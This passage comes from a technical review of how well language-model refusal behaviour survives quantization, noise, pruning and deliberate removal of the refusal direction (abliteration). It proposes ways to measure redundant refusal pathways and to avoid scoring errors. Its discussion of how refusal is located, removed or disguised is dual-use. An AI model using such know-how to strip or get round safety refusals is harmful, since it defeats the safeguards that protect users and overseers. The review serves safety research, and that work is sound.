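The pattern of gains does not fit the theory well. Weight noise is the damage most similar to the perturbed copies, but the ten steps changed nothing at level 2 of that noise. The clearest gains came from rounding, where 8.3% and 5.7% correspond to 25 and 17 replies out of 300. When both weights and activations had four bits, the score based on stock refusal phrases worsened slightly, from 31.7% to 33.3%.

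Some of the gain under rounding may be luck. Liu and colleagues tried updating only four layers, chosen in three different ways, and the three models had almost identical perplexity before rounding. With 4-bit weights, their ASR on the HarmBench classifier was 9.0%, 11.3% and 13.7%, compared with 9.0% before the zeroth-order steps and 6.7% when the steps updated every layer. A tiny change can move a weight across the boundary between two rounded values, so small differences between models can become much larger after rounding. Results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct were also small and mixed.

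Longer zeroth-order training may have a larger effect. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) used it for unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular material. Compared with ordinary training, it removed less of the material at first, but the removal held up better after quantization and after retraining on the forgotten material. The finished model seemed to lie in a different region of weight space from an ordinarily trained one, and ten zeroth-order steps from an ordinary solution are unlikely to move a model that far.

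Another method trains against the worst small weight change instead of an average one. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) find the small change that most increases the safety error, then update the model to reduce the error at that point. They apply this only to weights linked to safety, because changes to fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case increase. In their approximation, the weights can move further before the model becomes unsafe if the error has lower curvature, and cutting the curvature to a quarter would double that distance. Their experiments covered unfamiliar requests and mislabeled training data, but not compression or noise.

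### Spreading a signal and hiding it

A model can also keep refusing after an attempt to remove its refusal direction because the search fails to find the right one. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edits a model's weights to disguise the refusal signal while later layers still respond to it. Truong acknowledges that this makes the signal harder to locate but does not strengthen it. The protection was modest in Llama-3-8B and larger in Gemma-2-9B, but Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 56% to 34%.

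Hiding the refusal signal does not protect it from rounding, noise or hardware faults, which can damage it whether or not anyone can find it. Spreading refusal can help against such accidental damage too, but only if it creates functional redundancy, meaning a spare pathway that can still produce refusal when another fails.

Extended refusals may work partly by making the refusal direction harder to find. Because they open with a neutral overview, replies to harmful and harmless requests can start with similar words, and the model may not compute whether to refuse until later in the reply. Abu Shairah and colleagues looked for the refusal direction only in activations from before the reply begins, so they may have missed this later computation. If so, the refusal rates above 90% partly reflect a failed search and overstate how well these models can refuse with a pathway missing.

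## How to measure degradation and redundancy

If a model still refuses after researchers remove a component, it may have a spare pathway, or the researchers may have removed the wrong component. The refusal rate can also stay steady while the model's margin for refusing over complying shrinks, and an apparent collapse can result from how the responses are scored. Developers who want to compress a model safely or train it for redundancy need tests that distinguish these cases, and no common measure does so alone.

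| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE (average depth of the safety basin) | How well refusal holds under random weight changes | Whether refusal declines or collapses |
| Flip rate | The share of original refusals lost | New refusals |
| Midpoint of the damage curve | The dose that halves refusal | Steepness, and everything else if the doses lie on one side of it |
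| Per-channel reduction | Whether finer rounding would save refusals | All damage other than rounding |
| Stable rank | How varied the refusal signals are across requests | Whether one signal can replace another |
| Loss after removing one component | Whether refusal needs that component | Backups |

When Xu and colleagues rounded the cache of Yi-1.5-9B to two bits, the model answered 54.9% of the harmful requests it had previously refused on one benchmark. Its refusal rate on harmless requests also rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, which the flip rate does not measure because it covers only harmful requests.

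Averaging errors on harmful and harmless requests into one score can hide a loss of safe behavior. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from four small models and then briefly retrained them. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of harmful requests and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and one form of retraining, it refused 50% and 6%. The average of harmful requests refused and harmless requests answered fell only from 73% to 72%, even though the model had lost nearly half its refusals of harmful requests.

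Estimating a midpoint takes more data than most experiments collect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* requires at least five doses that span at least a fourfold range and fall on both sides of the midpoint. Only one of 25 pairs of curves from an earlier study met this standard.

### Removing two components together

Backups show up when researchers remove components in combination. Let L(A) be the number of percentage points by which refusal falls without component A. The pairwise redundancy measure is then

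excess = L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B)

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests. It refuses 97% with component A removed, 96% with component B removed and 19% with both removed. The separate losses are 2 and 3 points, and the joint loss is 80, which is 75 points more than their sum. This is evidence that each component can compensate for the loss of the other, although testing each one alone would have made both look unimportant.

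Studies of the roundworm *C. elegans* use the same comparison. *Flow-based network analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (2015) looked for pairs of neurons where removing both has more effect than the two separate removals combined. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (2019) predicted pairs that are essential together even though neither neuron is essential alone.

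The sign of the measure can be misread because some researchers use "redundancy" for the opposite pattern. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) applies the word to components whose joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. If refusal drops by 80 points whether A, B or both are removed, the excess is −80. The two effects overlap, but refusal depends on both components, so neither can substitute for the other.

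*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large positive excess in GPT-2 Small on the task of naming the person who receives something in a sentence. Three attention heads normally supply the name, and earlier research had identified eight backup heads. The model's margin for the right name was 2.57 with all heads intact. It fell by 0.28 when the three main heads were removed, by 0.30 when the eight backups were removed, and by 1.30 when all eleven were removed. The excess was therefore 0.72, the amount by which the joint drop exceeded the sum of the two separate drops. For a random set of heads of the same size, the joint effect roughly equaled the sum of the separate effects.

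Removing heads one at a time would have missed these eight backups, because none ranked among the 20 heads with the largest individual effects. Gong and colleagues then removed the three main heads first and ranked the others by how much their effects grew. This put six of the eight backups in the top 20. The documented list of backups still seems incomplete, because removing the main heads raised the direct contribution of the eight backups by 1.1 and that of the remaining 133 heads by about 1.2.

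Testing components in pairs can also miss redundancy. If any one of three pathways can produce refusal, removing two of them changes nothing, and the excess is zero for every pair. Testing all combinations quickly takes many tests, since ten components form 45 pairs and 120 triples. Gong and colleagues avoid this by removing a whole known group at once and testing each remaining component with and without that group. For refusal, a developer could do this in rounds, adding each newly found backup to the group until refusal fails.

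### When a large excess is misleading

A refusal rate cannot exceed 100%, so it doesn't show how much spare margin a model has. This ceiling can produce an excess even when there is no backup. Suppose every request has a refusal margin of 5, and the model refuses whenever the margin is positive.

| Model | Refusal lost without A, B, both | Margin lost without A, B, both |
|---|---|---|
| Spare margin only | 0, 0, 100 points | 4, 4, 8 |
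| Real backup | 0, 0, 100 points | 1, 0, 8 |

Both models have an excess of 100 points in refusal. In margins, the excess is 7 in the second model and zero in the first, where the effects of the two components are additive.

The first model tolerates the loss of either component, but other damage can leave it unable to do so. If rounding lowers every margin by 2, both models have a margin of 3 left. The first then stops refusing when it loses A, while the second keeps refusing because losing A lowers its margin by only 1. A developer who tested the removals and the rounding separately would have seen no difference between the models.

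Refusal rates also cannot fall below zero, which can hide redundancy. If removing A lowers the refusal rate by 60 points and removing B lowers it by 70, the joint loss cannot exceed 100, so its excess over the sum of the separate losses is at most −30, even if the components compensate for each other. Margins also avoid this problem, but scores based on the first token only roughly predict whether a model will refuse.

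Matched random removals provide another check. The developer finds random components that each reduce the margin as much as B does when removed alone, then removes each of them together with A. These combinations disable refusal in the spare-margin model, just as removing A and B does, but mostly do not in the model with a real backup. Matching only the number of neurons is not enough, because most random neurons have almost no effect.

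As controls, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the main heads in damage to the task, effect on the output and depth in the network. Removing these groups did not reveal the known backups. The resulting rankings scored about 0.40, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 when they removed the real main heads.

A positive excess in margins still doesn't prove that a dormant backup switched on, because a counterweight, as described by Ahmad and colleagues, also produces one. Suppose component B lowers the margin by 0.7 in the intact model but by only 0.1 once the main component, A, is removed. The excess is 0.6, even though B never supports refusal. The developer should therefore check that removing B after A lowers the margin.

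Weakening A in steps shows whether B responds in proportion or switches on at a threshold. When Gong and colleagues removed a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the main heads' signal in GPT-2 Small, the output of the documented backups grew by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%. The growth is nearly linear, so even the best-known backups in a language model seem to respond in proportion.

### Equal dose and equal ability

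Which of two models ranks higher can depend on what the developer holds constant. In this invented example, ability is the share of its original above-chance score that each model keeps.

| Dose | Model A: refusal | Model A: ability | Model B: refusal | Model B: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 92% | 95% |
| 2 | 85% | 97% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 95% | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 40% | 90% | 30% | 65% |

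Model A refuses more harmful requests than model B at every dose of damage. But when both models have 95% of their ability left, A refuses 70% of harmful requests and B refuses 92%. At 90% ability, A refuses 40% and B refuses 80%.

Comparing models at equal dose is right for an operator who has already chosen a four-bit format or who worries about hardware faults. Comparing them at equal ability matters more when someone can choose the dose, such as an operator who compresses a model until its quality becomes unacceptable, or a person who deliberately removes refusal and wants the model to remain useful. Neither comparison is enough alone, since B's advantage at equal ability could come from entanglement rather than redundancy.

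The result also depends on which ability the developer measures. After pruning, the four models that Dhoka and colleagues tested kept 57% to 87% of their raw scores on a knowledge exam but at most 5% of their ability to call software functions correctly. The raw exam scores also overstate how much knowledge the models kept, because the pruned Llama-3.2-1B kept 76% of its score while doing no better than guessing. Two models with the same exam score could differ greatly in how useful they are as agents.

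### A test protocol

A developer can start with damage that is likely to occur in practice, such as conversion to the storage formats the model will ship in and a short run of harmless fine-tuning, then add random noise and targeted removal of parts of the model. If the model was trained for redundancy, at least one test should use a kind of damage that the developer did not use in that training or in choosing its settings.

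A first pass with widely spaced doses locates the transition, and a second tests more closely spaced doses within it. The spacing of the second pass depends on the steepness h. For five doses to cover the fall from 90% to 10% of the original refusal rate, each should be about 1.7 times the previous one if h is 2, or 1.12 times if h is 10. Rounding precision changes in whole bits, but rounding a growing number of layers gives intermediate steps. For example, Yi-1.5-9B lost 73.5% of its refusals when Xu and colleagues rounded the cache of its first ten layers to three bits.

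The number of requests limits how precisely the curve can be measured. A measured refusal rate of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94% with 100 requests, and 87% to 92% with 500. The excess combines four measured rates, so its error is larger. With 100 requests, the excess of 75 points in the first example has a standard error of about 5 points if the errors are independent. With a similar error, an excess of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from zero.

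Testing more requests doesn't make up for too few training runs. Dhoka and colleagues found four apparent gains in mathematics from a new way of choosing the retraining data. All four held up when the researchers resampled the test questions, but only one did when they also resampled the three training runs. Developers who claim that a training method creates redundancy should repeat the training with several seeds, and repeat any random damage as well. They should also report the result for the worst-performing damaged copy alongside the average.

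Each reply to a harmful request should be classified as a refusal, a coherent answer or incoherent text, and rates should be calculated over all requests. Suppose a damaged model gives 30 refusals, 10 coherent answers and 60 incoherent replies. It refuses 30% of all requests but 75% of those that receive a coherent reply. Reporting either figure alone would mislead. Dropping incoherent replies also shrinks the sample. In one accepted result from *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, only eight of 200 requests were still usable in both settings at the worst dose. With eight replies, a 50% refusal rate has a confidence interval of roughly 22% to 78%.

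Researchers should also test the same damaged copies on two sets of harmless requests, one ordinary and one that sounds dangerous, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass the safety test.

### Scoring errors that look like cliffs

A scorer with the same error rates at every dose changes the height of a damage curve but not the dose at which it falls. If the error rates change with the dose, the curve can fall even when the model's behavior doesn't change. Suppose a model truly refuses 95% of harmful requests at two neighboring doses, and the scorer wrongly counts 5% of non-refusals as refusals at both. If the scorer detects 90% of real refusals at the lower dose, the measured refusal rate is 86%. If damage at the higher dose changes the model's wording so that the scorer detects only 20%, the measured rate drops to 19%, although the model still refuses 95% of requests.

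Phrase matching is especially vulnerable to this because a model tends to start most of its refusals the same way, so a slight change in the most probable opening can affect nearly all of them. Studies of compression still use phrase matching, including *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

Some known scoring errors have small causes. Dhoka and colleagues found that their scorer missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, which Llama-3.2 uses. Yi-1.5-9B sometimes wrote "I can not" instead of "I cannot", so Xu and colleagues had to remove spaces before matching phrases. Peng and colleagues had the opposite problem when they tested a Llama-2 model without safety training. The model repeated its system prompt, and their scorer counted the repetition as a refusal.

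Phrase matching can understate a loss of refusal as well as exaggerate it. When Li and colleagues silenced neurons in one model, a judge model measured a drop in refusals 1.88 times as large as the drop measured by phrase matching.

Judge models don't depend on exact phrases, but they often disagree with one another. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven safety judges and found an overall agreement of 0.232, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.033 to 0.668. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also found only moderate correlations and warns against treating one judge's attack success rate as the truth.

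*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges against human labels and found that they performed close to chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The result probably understates how accurate judges are in ordinary use, because people labeled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. In the study by Xu and colleagues, which included plain refusals, the judge agreed with human labels 94% of the time.

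Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the replies. On direct harmful requests, one judge was right on 45% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. A heavily damaged copy may write as differently from the original as another model would, so a judge's accuracy on the original is weak evidence of its accuracy past the transition.

Using several judges helps less than it seems to, because they can make the same mistakes. For some kinds of request, the four judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong, so a cliff that appears under every judge could still be a shared error. It is better to have people label a sample of replies from just before and just after the drop, without telling them which dose produced each reply. If the measured margins also shrink towards zero as the dose approaches the drop, the cliff is probably real.

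### What a claim of trained redundancy should show

Evidence for trained redundancy should start with a new search of the finished model that finds at least two pathways. Refusal has to survive when the developer disables either one alone and fail when both are disabled. That failure shows that the search has found what the model relies on. In Coalson and Hong's Llama-3-8B, refusal never failed, even with ten directions removed.

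Removing the parts together should cause a greater loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone, in both margins and refusal rates. The joint loss should also exceed the loss from matched random removals. A comparison model with the same amount of ordinary safety training should show a clearly smaller excess of joint loss over the sum. Otherwise, the redundancy may have existed already or may come from extra safety training in general.

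The pathways also need to fail under different damage. A developer could check this by making 100 copies of the model, adding different random noise to each, and testing each pathway in every copy while the other is disabled. If each pathway fails in 20 copies and the failures are independent, both would fail in about four. If both fail in 18, the pathways share a weakness, and the second adds little protection against noise.

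Finally, the advantage should appear at equal doses of a kind of damage that training did not include, without a large rise in refusals of harmless requests. If it appears only under the removal method used in training, the developer should claim resistance only to that method.
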